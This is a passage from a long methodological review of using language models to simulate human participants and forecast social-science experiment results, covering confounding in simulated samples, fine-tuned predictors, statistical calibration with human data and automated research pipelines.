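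For comparison, about 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price. Fewer of them wanted to buy at higher prices. In the simulation, purchases first rose with the price and then fell. If simulated shoppers respond as though competing products have become more expensive too, a price increase will deter too few of them.

People also infer things such as quality from a price, and those inferences are part of the price's effect. But a price cannot change a shopper's income or what the shopper paid last month. In a human experiment, these facts exist before the treatment, and random assignment balances them between groups. In a simulation, the model generates the shopper's past when the price is already in the prompt, so the price can influence that past.

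Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, state the problem formally. Let L be the traits in the prompt, x the traits the prompt leaves out and a the condition. The average simulated answer is

E[Y | a, L] = Σ<sub>x</sub> E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

In a randomized experiment, the last term would be P(x | L), because the condition cannot affect who the participants are. In a simulation, the condition can change which participants the model imagines. Suppose the prompt does not mention party, Democrats give an average fairness rating of 25 and Republicans 35, and adding the supplier sentence raises everyone's rating by 4 points. If the original story leads the model to play Republicans half the time, the control average is 30. If the added sentence sounds like something a business owner would say and raises the Republican share to 70%, the treatment average is 0.7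 × 39 + 0.3 × 29 = 36. The simulated effect is then 6 points, of which 2 come from the change in imagined participants, even though both averages are within 2 points of the human ones.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for such changes by asking simulated respondents about traits that a treatment should not change, such as race and citizenship. In one test, each respondent read one of two leading statements before a political question. For most of the six models, the traits differed between the two conditions. The team measured the difference as a distance from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. In the shovel example, the distance for party would be 0.2.

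Some of the measured distance is noise, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 30 answers per condition, a trait split evenly between two values would show a distance of about 0.1 by chance. The choice of trait also matters, because reading a political statement might really change someone's stated ideology but cannot change their race.

### Remedies and their costs

Putting more details in the prompt leaves the model fewer to fill in, but it can also introduce new errors. Demographic details brought Gui and Toubia's simulated demand closer to the human pattern but did not fully correct it. When the prompt fixed the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more, because the prompt had drawn attention to a price that many real shoppers would ignore. When Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number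 of personal details from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose.

Lin and colleagues found that the kind of detail matters. In the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status made the imagined populations differ more between conditions for several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually made them more similar. The estimated effects also stabilized as the team added details, but the team did not compare them with human effects, so they may have stabilized at the wrong values.

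Richer profiles can also make the relationships between simulated answers more realistic. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated Americans' retirement saving to replicate an earlier survey study. Profiles with only demographic facts reproduced the separate links between saving and each of financial knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future. Only profiles with many survey answers also reproduced how these three factors interact. The study had no treatment, so it doesn't show whether richer profiles make treatment effects more accurate.

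Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is random, give its range and state that the customer sees only one price. This improved accuracy for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397. This is still poor, since always answering 50% would give an average error of at most 0.5.

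The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior. Part of the improvement may come from that change, which makes the method more like a direct forecast. Revealing the design is also risky for well-known experiments, because it may help the model recognize the study and repeat the published result.

Gui and Toubia argue that better models will still need clear prompts. If a prompt can be read as two questions with different answers, no model can answer both correctly. But a researcher usually means only one of them, and a better model might infer which. Training on human answers reduced the error far more than rewording the prompts did, to 0.113 when the prompts also revealed the design, but it requires the human data that simulation is supposed to replace.

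### Why forecasts of American surveys looked better

These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found for 70 American survey experiments. A correlation measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects, while Li and Ji measured how far the forecasts missed. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, GPT-4's uncorrected forecasts had a root mean squared error of 10.9 points, which is fairly close to the average miss of about 9 points for Li and Ji's models. The 70 experiments also covered many subjects, so their effects probably varied much more than those of 11 climate interventions, which would raise the correlation.

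Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas, which depends on how well the models rank them. Their main results do not show how well the models ranked the 11 interventions, though one could work this out from their data.

The strength of the model also matters. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* compared language models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines with or without an AI-generated credibility label. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Yet Llama's changes in ratings correlated at 0.72 with the human ones across combinations of headline, label and political group, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 0.85 for Gemma. A weak model can thus rank changes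 fairly well and still get their size badly wrong. This was one experiment, and a label such as "Inaccurate" makes the direction of the change easy to guess.

Using a stronger model does not always produce accurate treatment effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports a correlation of only about 0.5 between simulated and human effects for the 156 published psychology and management experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou simulated, even though their models included GPT-4.

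The evidence is mixed on whether models' predictions are less accurate in some countries than in others. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4's predictions were less accurate for non-Western settings in what appears to be an earlier version of Chen, Hu and Lu's test on field experiments. In the climate experiment, Claude's effect errors were 2.3 points smaller in the richer countries of the OECD than elsewhere, but Gemini's were about the same in both. No study has run the same tasks with the same strong model in the United States and abroad to separate the influence of country from that of outcome type.

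Confounding could help explain why GPT-4 ranked the American effects well but exaggerated them. Hewitt and colleagues did not tell the simulated participants about the experimental design. If a message also leads the model to imagine people who are more receptive to it, as in the shovel example, the simulated effects will be too large but may stay in roughly the right order. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Lin and colleagues' check offers a way to do so. If the explanation is right, GPT-4 should have exaggerated most in the experiments where the simulated participants' race, party or other fixed traits differed most between conditions.

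## Training on human data and combining models with human samples

Gui and Toubia reduced the errors in their simulated shoppers far more by training the model on human answers than by rewording the prompt. Continuing a model's training in this way is called *fine-tuning*. Other researchers have done it on a much larger scale and then asked the model about a new experiment. Another approach keeps human participants in the new experiment and uses the model only to make the estimate more precise. This approach can't forecast the result before any data exist, but it protects the estimate from the model's mistakes.

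### Fine-tuning on survey experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. All the experiments came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, the American program that supplied most of the archive of 70 survey experiments. An AI agent rewrote each response as text giving the participant's demographic details, what the participant read, the question and the answer. The team then trained two small open-weight models to predict the answer from the rest of the text, and named the trained models Socrates.

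For the main test, they trained the models on 170 studies and held out the other 40 entirely. They scored the models by *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move along the response scale to match the human distribution. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Individual accuracy in the table is 100% minus the average error, expressed as a percentage of the response scale.

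| | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Socrates (fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown five real answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |

Fine-tuning cut the distance between Qwen's answers and people's by 26%, making Qwen's answers 13% closer than GPT-4o's. These gains look smaller against stronger baselines. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's answers were no closer to people's than answers spread evenly over the scale, and telling it to reason before answering achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement without any training. Its lead over GPT-4o shrinks to 6% when GPT-4o sees five real answers.

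Individual accuracy fell because varied answers match the spread of human answers better but miss individuals by more than a typical answer would. Training the model instead to prefer one person's answer to another's raised accuracy to 74.0% but left a distance of 0.181 from the human distribution. Researchers therefore have to decide before training whether they want to predict individuals or match the distribution.

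Kolluri and colleagues also held out a quarter of the conditions within studies. On these, the trained model improved on the untrained one, Llama 3 8B, by 71%. This test is easier than it looks because a model can copy answers from the study's other conditions. If three groups in the shovel experiment average 30, 31 and 33, copying their answers comes close to a fourth group's 34 without using the new sentence. A fair benchmark would be the answers in the training conditions, but the published comparison uses only evenly spread answers and resampled human data.

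The scores also measure how well models predict answers rather than treatment effects, and Li and Ji's climate simulations showed that predictions of answers can improve while predictions of effects get worse. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* provides more direct evidence for Chiron, a fine-tuned model from Peking University. Few journals release individual answers, so the team created artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects of 63 experiments, and trained the model on those. On held-out experiments, its average error was 0.224 SD, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 SD for leading chatbots.

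The chatbots' average errors were so large (above 1 SD) that always predicting zero would probably have beaten every one of them. It would therefore be more useful to measure how far Chiron improves on zero. The comparison also covers only 25 effects from eight studies. All of the studies came from established journals, so contamination could have helped any of the models.

### Centaur and its critics

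The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Its training dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, many of them games in which a participant repeatedly picks an option and sees the reward. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far.

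Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−0.44</sup>, or 64%. The typical probability was 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for each task.

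Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a two-option game, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Centaur accounts for from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in human data, depending on the task.

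Critics suspect that Centaur predicts well by spotting patterns in sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialized models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it could not see earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". It beat the specialized models on two of the tasks when given only the list of choices.

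Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions, but their results support a weaker claim. Centaur did significantly better with the full text on every task, so it does use information about the task. When the instructions are removed, a description of each round remains, and a reader could often work out the rules from it. A forecaster who can see that a participant has been ignoring the order to press "J" also has good reason not to predict "J". In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks do not refute the wider program but do "shift the burden of proof".

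*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) makes the more damaging criticism for anyone who wants forecasts. It distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. Suppose a participant plays 100 rounds with two slot machines, and the better machine changes after round 50. The participant picks the first machine for 55 rounds and then the second for the other 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule generates the sequence itself, it never switches machines, so it misses the behavior the experiment was designed to study.

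Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama's own play looked more human. In a second game, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, as people tend to do. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, a specialized model did better at both prediction and generation.

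Binz and colleagues had earlier let Centaur play the second game on its own and found that its rewards and exploration were human-like, so the two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. The slot-machine data in Namazova's test also came from a simple learning model rather than from people. But an experiment that nobody has run has no earlier choices to condition on, so forecasting it depends on simulating behavior without them, which is the ability with less support.

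A separate objection is that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. The lack of mechanisms matters for psychological theory but much less for forecasting. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold is useful for predicting the shapes of proteins even though it doesn't simulate how they fold.

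### Beyond the range of the training data

Testing on held-out data can give false confidence if those data closely resemble the training data. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, examined a simpler method that uses a language model to turn a text into a list of numbers and a regression to predict behavior from those numbers. Across several published datasets, such predictors could do well on randomly held-out cases but make large errors outside the range of behavior they had been trained on, and some predictions reversed the true relationship.

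Random holdouts mostly test *interpolation*, or filling gaps between known cases. Schlegelmilch and Dome illustrate the problem with a study of sleep loss. A model trained on people with no sleep loss and people with severe sleep loss can place moderate sleep loss between them. A model trained only on people with no or moderate sleep loss will tend to miss any further decline under severe sleep loss, because it treats severe cases like moderate ones, which are the most similar text.

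A predictor trained on shovel prices between $10 and $20 could also get the direction of an effect wrong. If the text "$100" resembles "$10" more than it resembles "$20", the predictor could forecast that people would find $100 fairer than $20.

Fine-tuning changes the language model, so these results don't show that Socrates or Centaur fails in the same way, but they do show the need for a harder test. Kolluri and colleagues held out whole studies, which is stricter than holding out random answers, but their 40 test studies came from the same program and country as the training studies. The harder test would hold out the largest effects and check whether the model still puts the conditions in the right order. Schlegelmilch and Dome also suggest training the model on different subsets and comparing its predictions for the same cases. Large differences would suggest that the predictions depend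 on which cases were in the training data.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

A model may be wrong about the next experiment no matter how a researcher trains or tests it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* therefore recommends *statistical calibration* for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. The researcher collects some human answers in the new study and uses them to correct the model's predictions. One widely used version is called *prediction-powered inference*.

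Suppose a researcher wants the average fairness rating in a population. A model predicts the ratings of N people who have not been surveyed, and a smaller random sample of n people from the same population provide real answers. Let S be a prediction and Y a real answer. The estimate is

average of S over the N people + average of (Y − S) over the n people

For example, the predictions average 45.0 over 10,000 profiles. For the 500 people in the human sample, the predictions average 44.6 and the real answers average 29.8, a gap of −14.8. The estimate is 45.0 − 14.8 = 30.2.

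The model's bias cancels because it appears in both terms. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the first average would be 65.0 and the gap −34.8, and the estimate would still be 30.2. In general, the estimate's expected value is E[S] + E[Y] − E[S] = E[Y], whatever the quality of the model. The predictions help only by showing how the human sample differs from the larger group. Here the model predicts that the 500 people would rate the price slightly lower than the population would, so the estimate is 0.4 points above their average.

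A poor model can still make the estimate noisier. To prevent this, researchers multiply the predictions by a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(S̄<sub>N</sub> − S̄<sub>n</sub>)

The bars denote averages. The estimate ignores the model when λ is 0 and matches the previous formula when λ is 1. It remains unbiased for any fixed λ because the two averages of S have the same expected value.

If N is very large, S̄<sub>N</sub> is almost constant, and the variance of the estimate is

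[σ<sub>Y</sub>² + λ²σ<sub>S</sub>² − 2λρσ<sub>Y</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>] / n

where σ<sub>Y</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> are the standard deviations of answers and predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>S</sub>, and substituting that value gives σ<sub>Y</sub>²(1 − ρ²)/n. The best possible weight therefore reduces the variance by the squared correlation. With fewer predictions the gain shrinks to ρ² × N/(N + n), so it is halved if there are only as many predicted people as real ones.

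The table shows the variance relative to using human answers alone. It assumes ample predictions, and for λ = 1 it also assumes that predictions vary as much as answers do.

| Correlation ρ | Variance with λ = 1 | Variance with the best λ | People saved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 810 |

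Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 for digital twins, which lets a researcher reduce the sample by only 4%. Giving the predictions full weight would be worse than ignoring them.

### Experiments with two groups

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops this idea for randomized experiments. The simplest approach corrects the treatment and control averages separately, each with its own weight, then subtracts one from the other.

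It is usually better to have the model predict both answers for each person outside the human sample, one with the treatment (S<sup>1</sup>) and one without (S<sup>0</sup>). With full weight, the estimated effect is then

average of (S<sup>1</sup> − S<sup>0</sup>) + average of (Y − S<sup>1</sup>) in the treatment group − average of (Y − S<sup>0</sup>) in the control group

Suppose the model forecasts an 8-point effect in the shovel experiment, twice the true size. In the human treatment group, answers average 34 and predictions 53, a gap of −19. In the control group, answers average 30 and predictions 45, a gap of −15. Adding the treatment gap to the forecast and subtracting the control gap gives an estimate of 8 − 19 + 15 = 4 points. Predicting both answers for the same person helps because someone with a high predicted rating in one condition usually has a high one in the other, so the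 difference between the two predictions varies less across people than either prediction does.

These guarantees hold only if the human sample and the additional people come from the same population, the researcher assigns treatments at random, and the predictions do not use the answers they are meant to correct. A researcher who fine-tunes the model on the experiment's own data must therefore train it on some participants and apply it to others. The same goes for the weights, which van Loon and Kanopka's software estimates on one half of the sample and applies to the other.

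Their guide to the software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), includes an example with a budget of $5,000, in which each human answer costs $5 and each prediction one cent. Spending the whole budget on human answers buys 1,000 of them and gives a standard error of 0.0595. Surveying 30 fewer people to pay for predictions about 7,500 others lowers it to 0.0431, about what 1,900 human answers would achieve. But the example generates its predictions from the human answers, which gives correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2, adding predictions to the 970 human answers would give at most the precision of about 1,010, barely more than the 1,000 the budget could buy without predictions.

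### Gains in real experiments

Researchers may not need special software or additional profiles. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can include the predictions in an ordinary regression, as they would age or education. The regression estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and that weight drops toward zero if they are useless. Any bias from estimating the weight is negligible except in very small samples.

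This approach was tried in four experiments. Two tested whether people are more likely to choose organ donation or green energy when it is the default, with 600 participants each. The other two tested a marketing email and a new search ranking on a large online platform.

| Experiment | Reduction in variance from AI predictions | Reduction from conventional data |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 2.1% | 4% |
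| Green energy | 13.7% | 14% |
| Marketing email | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Search ranking | 1.3% | 15.5% |

The conventional data were survey scores for the default experiments, purchase histories for the email experiment, and earlier platform activity for the search experiment. A language model had selected the relevant survey scores, so it contributed to the conventional data too. In the search experiment, using both sources reduced the variance by 16.4%, less than one percentage point more than using earlier activity alone.

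Without this adjustment, using the predictions at full weight in the same default experiments increased the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. A still riskier method uses the model's prediction as the answer each person would have given in the other condition. For green energy, this method turned a 25-point increase into a 20-point decrease.

Predictions may help more when useful information is in text that a conventional regression cannot use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gives the example of a trial testing whether free access increases citations of scientific papers. A language model can use the abstracts to predict which papers will attract attention even without free access.

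A model can forecast treatment effects accurately without reducing the number of participants a study needs. Suppose it correctly predicts an average rating of 30 in the control group and 34 in the treatment group, but predicts the same rating for everyone within a group. The study would need just as many participants, because the correlation between predicted and actual ratings within each group is zero. A model that ranks individuals well would let the study use many fewer participants, even if it cannot predict the treatment effect. Fine-tuning for this purpose should therefore aim to improve predictions of individual differences. Raising the within-group correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, would increase the reduction in participants from 4% to 16%.

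### A model's worth in people

Several measures express the value of a model as a number of human respondents, but they answer different questions. Gao and colleagues define the *equivalent sample size* as the smallest number of real cases with which a conventional algorithm, trained on the same task, predicts at least as accurately as the language model:

N* = min{N : e<sub>N</sub> ≤ e<sub>LLM</sub>}

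Here e<sub>N</sub> is the algorithm's expected error after training on N people, and e<sub>LLM</sub> is the language model's error. In the American household survey, N* was about 20 for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting whether someone owned a home. Anyone with data on more than a few dozen workers would therefore predict wages better by training an algorithm, while the language model would be quite useful for predicting homeownership. N* also depends on the algorithm, since a weak one needs more data to match the language model.

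Gao and colleagues contrast this with two other definitions. One is an older measure by Erev and co-authors (2007), designed for theories of behavior in games. It is the number of people a researcher would need to observe before their average predicted as well as the theory. This measure compares the theory with a simple average rather than a trained algorithm.

Huang and co-authors (2025) instead ask how many simulated answers a researcher can use and still have a valid confidence interval for the human population. Suppose simulated fairness ratings are 2 points too high on average and have an SD of 25. With 50 ratings, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side and contains the true average about 91% of the time. With 10,000, it extends only half a point and almost never contains the true average. A low limit on usable answers means that the model's bias soon outweighs the apparent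 precision gained by adding more.

In a mixed-subjects design, the model's value grows with the size of the human sample. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions add as much as about 42 extra people would in a study of 1,000, and 417 in a study of 10,000. But under Gao's definition, the model's value on a given task doesn't depend on how many people the researcher surveys.

One rough measure of a forecast's accuracy is the size of the human experiment that would estimate the effect equally well. An experiment with n people per group has a squared standard error of 2/n in squared SD units, so a forecast with a given mean squared error (MSE) matches an experiment with 2/MSE people per group. In Vivalt's May 2026 sample, GPT-6 Astra's MSE of 0.021 corresponds to about 95 people per group. But always predicting zero has an MSE of 0.040, which corresponds to 50 people per group, because most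 of the effects were small.

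## Use in automated research

A forecast as informative as data from about 95 participants per group is good enough for some steps of a research project but far too rough for others. This difference matters more when a language model runs much of the project, because fewer people are there to notice a bad forecast.

Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use models' forecasts and the risks they saw. The team also used its archives to assess three uses (pilot testing, choosing interventions and identifying effects that need replication) and two risks (bias and misuse). The table adds two more ambitious uses and ranks all five by how accurate the forecast has to be.

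| Use | What must be accurate | Does the evidence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting materials | Rough average answers | Mostly, for familiar questions |
| Choosing interventions | The order of effects within one experiment | Weakly |
| Flagging findings for replication | The rough size of an effect | Only if the model hasn't seen the published result |
| Setting sample sizes | The size of the effect and the spread of answers | Not for a single study |
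| Replacing the experiment | Size, direction, group differences and margin of error | No |

### What each use requires

A mistake in a simulated pilot does little harm because people still take part in the final study. Luke Hewitt makes this point in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), saying that trust in the model matters less when researchers use it only to help choose conditions or word a question. A simulation can reveal a question that nearly everyone will answer the same way. It is a poor way to find out whether instructions are confusing, since the model usually interprets them correctly, and the simulated residents of Baltimore showed far more knowledge of their city than real residents did.

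To help researchers choose between interventions, a model must rank them correctly within a single experiment. GPT-4's forecasts of megastudies were better than a random choice but too weak to rule out any intervention. Researchers might do better by testing a first batch of conditions on people and fine-tuning a model on the answers, since Kolluri and colleagues found that such training improves predictions for a study's remaining conditions. A model that can rank messages could also help someone pick the most harmful one.

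A researcher could flag doubtful findings by comparing published effects with a model's forecasts. Suppose a small study reports an effect of 0.40 SD with a standard error of 0.15, and a model forecasts 0.10 with a typical error of 0.12. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives about 0.22, so the published effect is probably too large. Contamination would make this check fail, because a model that has memorized the published result will also forecast 0.40, leaving no discrepancy to flag.

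Checking a study's data and code doesn't require a forecast. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a language model reran the calculations behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. With so many articles flagged, a flag alone isn't enough to decide which to examine first, and recalculating old data can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

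Choosing a sample size requires a more precise estimate of the effect than current forecasts provide. If a model forecasts an effect of 0.15 SD and its typical error is 0.12 SD, the study could need about 220 people per group (if the true effect is 0.27 SD) or about 17,800 (if it is 0.03 SD). David Broska, also in Miller's article, suggests running a small pilot with both people and a model to work out how many of each the main study should use. Such a pilot can measure the spread of human answers fairly well, which avoids one of the two errors in the earlier power calculation, but it is usually too small to measure the effect.

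A simulation that replaces an experiment has to be accurate on its own, because no later human data will correct it. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, treat such errors as a harm separate from invalid results, because they misrepresent what particular groups know and think. Khan and colleagues also note that simulation has ethical advantages where a study could hurt its participants. However, researchers cannot easily check simulations of such studies against human data.

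### A model as scientist and participant

Manning and colleagues released their automated system in 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in 2026. It runs a whole research project on simulated people, using GPT-4 at every step.

The user enters a phrase such as "two people bargaining over a mug". GPT-4 picks an outcome, in this case whether the two agree on a price, and three possible causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's attachment to the mug. Together these form a *structural causal model*, a set of equations specifying which variables affect which. The equations largely determine the experiment, because each cause has to vary while the others stay fixed. The system therefore creates a buyer and a seller for each of the 405 combinations of nine budgets, nine minimum prices and five levels of attachment.

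Separate instances of GPT-4 played the buyer and seller. They took turns until another instance judged that the conversation was over, or until they had made 20 statements. The system then asked whether there had been a deal and fitted the equation:

P(deal) = constant − 0.035 × minimum price + 0.037 × budget − 0.025 × attachment

Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the probability of a deal by 3.7 percentage points. In a simulated bail hearing, each earlier conviction added about $522 to the bail. Manning and colleagues chose the hypotheses themselves for the other two scenarios. Passing the bar exam raised a lawyer's chance of being hired by 75 percentage points, while the applicant's height had no clear effect. In an art auction with three bidders, the final price was usually close to the second-highest budget, as economic theory predicts. All four experiments took about five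 hours and cost just over $1,000.

The matching auction price is weak evidence that the simulated bidders think like people, because any bidders who keep bidding up to their budgets and then stop will produce that price.

When Manning and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the 12 coefficients directly, it got 10 of the signs right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times without the worst one. It was also poor at predicting individual auction prices:

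| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 8,628 |
| GPT-4 with the fitted equation | 1,505 |
| The fitted equation alone | 725 |
| Auction theory | 128 |

The equation improved GPT-4's predictions a great deal, but simply calculating the price from the equation would have been twice as accurate.

### Testing a hypothesis on its author

Automated research can easily become circular when the same model proposes hypotheses and simulates the participants. Suppose a model has learned, mostly from newspaper articles, that people forgive a price increase when it covers a cost. It proposes this as a hypothesis, and the same articles shape how it simulates customers. The simulation will support the hypothesis whether or not real customers forgive such increases.

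Bayes' rule shows how much such a test is worth:

odds after the test = odds before × P(support | true of people) / P(support | false of people)

If the simulation is equally likely to support true and false hypotheses, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the test provides no evidence about whether a hypothesis is true. In Cui and colleagues' replications, the ratio was about 1.03.

Manning's system rejected some hypotheses, such as the idea that a judge's earlier caseload affects bail. But for 10 of the 12 effects, GPT-4 correctly predicted whether the simulation would find statistical significance, so the significance tests added little to GPT-4's predictions.

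A model can be used to judge its own ideas if an external test can expose any bias in their favor. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed changes to machine-learning programs and forecast how much each change would help. They were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas (difference 0.01 SD, interval −0.06 to 0.08). If they had been, a real training run would have exposed the error.

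Researchers can also reason circularly when they validate the simulation itself. *Validating language models as study participants* describes papers in which researchers reproduce some human results with a model, then argue that the model can approximate human behavior more broadly in that area. In the same way, an automated system could check itself against a few famous experiments, then produce hundreds of findings that nobody has checked.

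One remedy is to test hypotheses on real participants before the system reports a finding. It might simulate 200 hypotheses and test the ten most promising on people. A poor simulation would then waste some of the budget but could not establish a false result by itself. Existing data can serve a similar purpose. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow used the original data from 923 economics articles to develop extensions of them. The model still chose what to analyse, but its predictions about people could not affect the observations.

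### Forecasts in other sciences

If models forecast chemistry as well as they forecast psychology, their success with human experiments may reflect general scientific knowledge rather than special insight into people. Neuroscience provided an early comparison. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used BrainBench, a test in which the forecaster picks which of two versions of a study's abstract has the real results. Models did better than neuroscientists, but recognizing the right result is much easier than predicting it from the methods alone.

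Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SciPredict*. They gave 15 models descriptions of experiments from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, and asked 405 questions about the outcomes. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old, so current models may do better.

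The experts' one large advantage was knowing when they could trust their own predictions. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought could hardly be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. The models also struggled to identify relevant background knowledge. Notes compiled by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

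Bansal and colleagues' machine-learning test used newer models. It covered 269 changes on eight tasks, with every result given in standard deviations (SDs) of the outcomes on the same task. R² is the square of the correlation between forecast and actual changes. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Correct direction | R² | Slope of forecasts on results | Slope of results on forecasts |
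|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the first set of slopes that models underestimate large changes, and contrast this with the exaggerated effects in social science. Much of the contrast comes from regressing forecasts on results rather than results on forecasts. The two slopes multiply to R², so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 1 in the last column and only 0.49 in the one before. The last column is the calibration slope used for human experiments, and by that measure all five models' forecasts were too spread out. Vivalt found a milder form of the same fault in forecasts of economics trials.

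The R² values may be higher than they would be in a real research program, because the models were told to make half of the changes harmful. Telling a helpful change from a harmful one is presumably easier than ranking changes that are all supposed to help. The study also has no human forecasts, so it can't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

The three tests are too different to rank the sciences by difficulty. They suggest that models can match specialists in several fields while remaining unreliable in all of them, so human behavior is not a special case. But ordinary people seem unusually good at forecasting it. Laypeople's pooled forecasts tracked the results of the 70 survey experiments almost as closely as GPT-4's did, and a random sample of adults probably couldn't do the same for protein crystals. A model that forecasts human experiments therefore has to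 outperform common sense, which is a stronger baseline there than in chemistry.

### What a good filter misses

A filter based on forecasts will also tend to favor common-sense ideas, for example when an automated laboratory has 100 ideas for raising vaccination rates and can test only 20 of them.

| Ideas | True effect (points) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 48 that fail, as expected | 0 | 0 |
| 30 that work a little, as expected | 2 | 2 |
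| 20 that work well, as expected | 4 | 4 |
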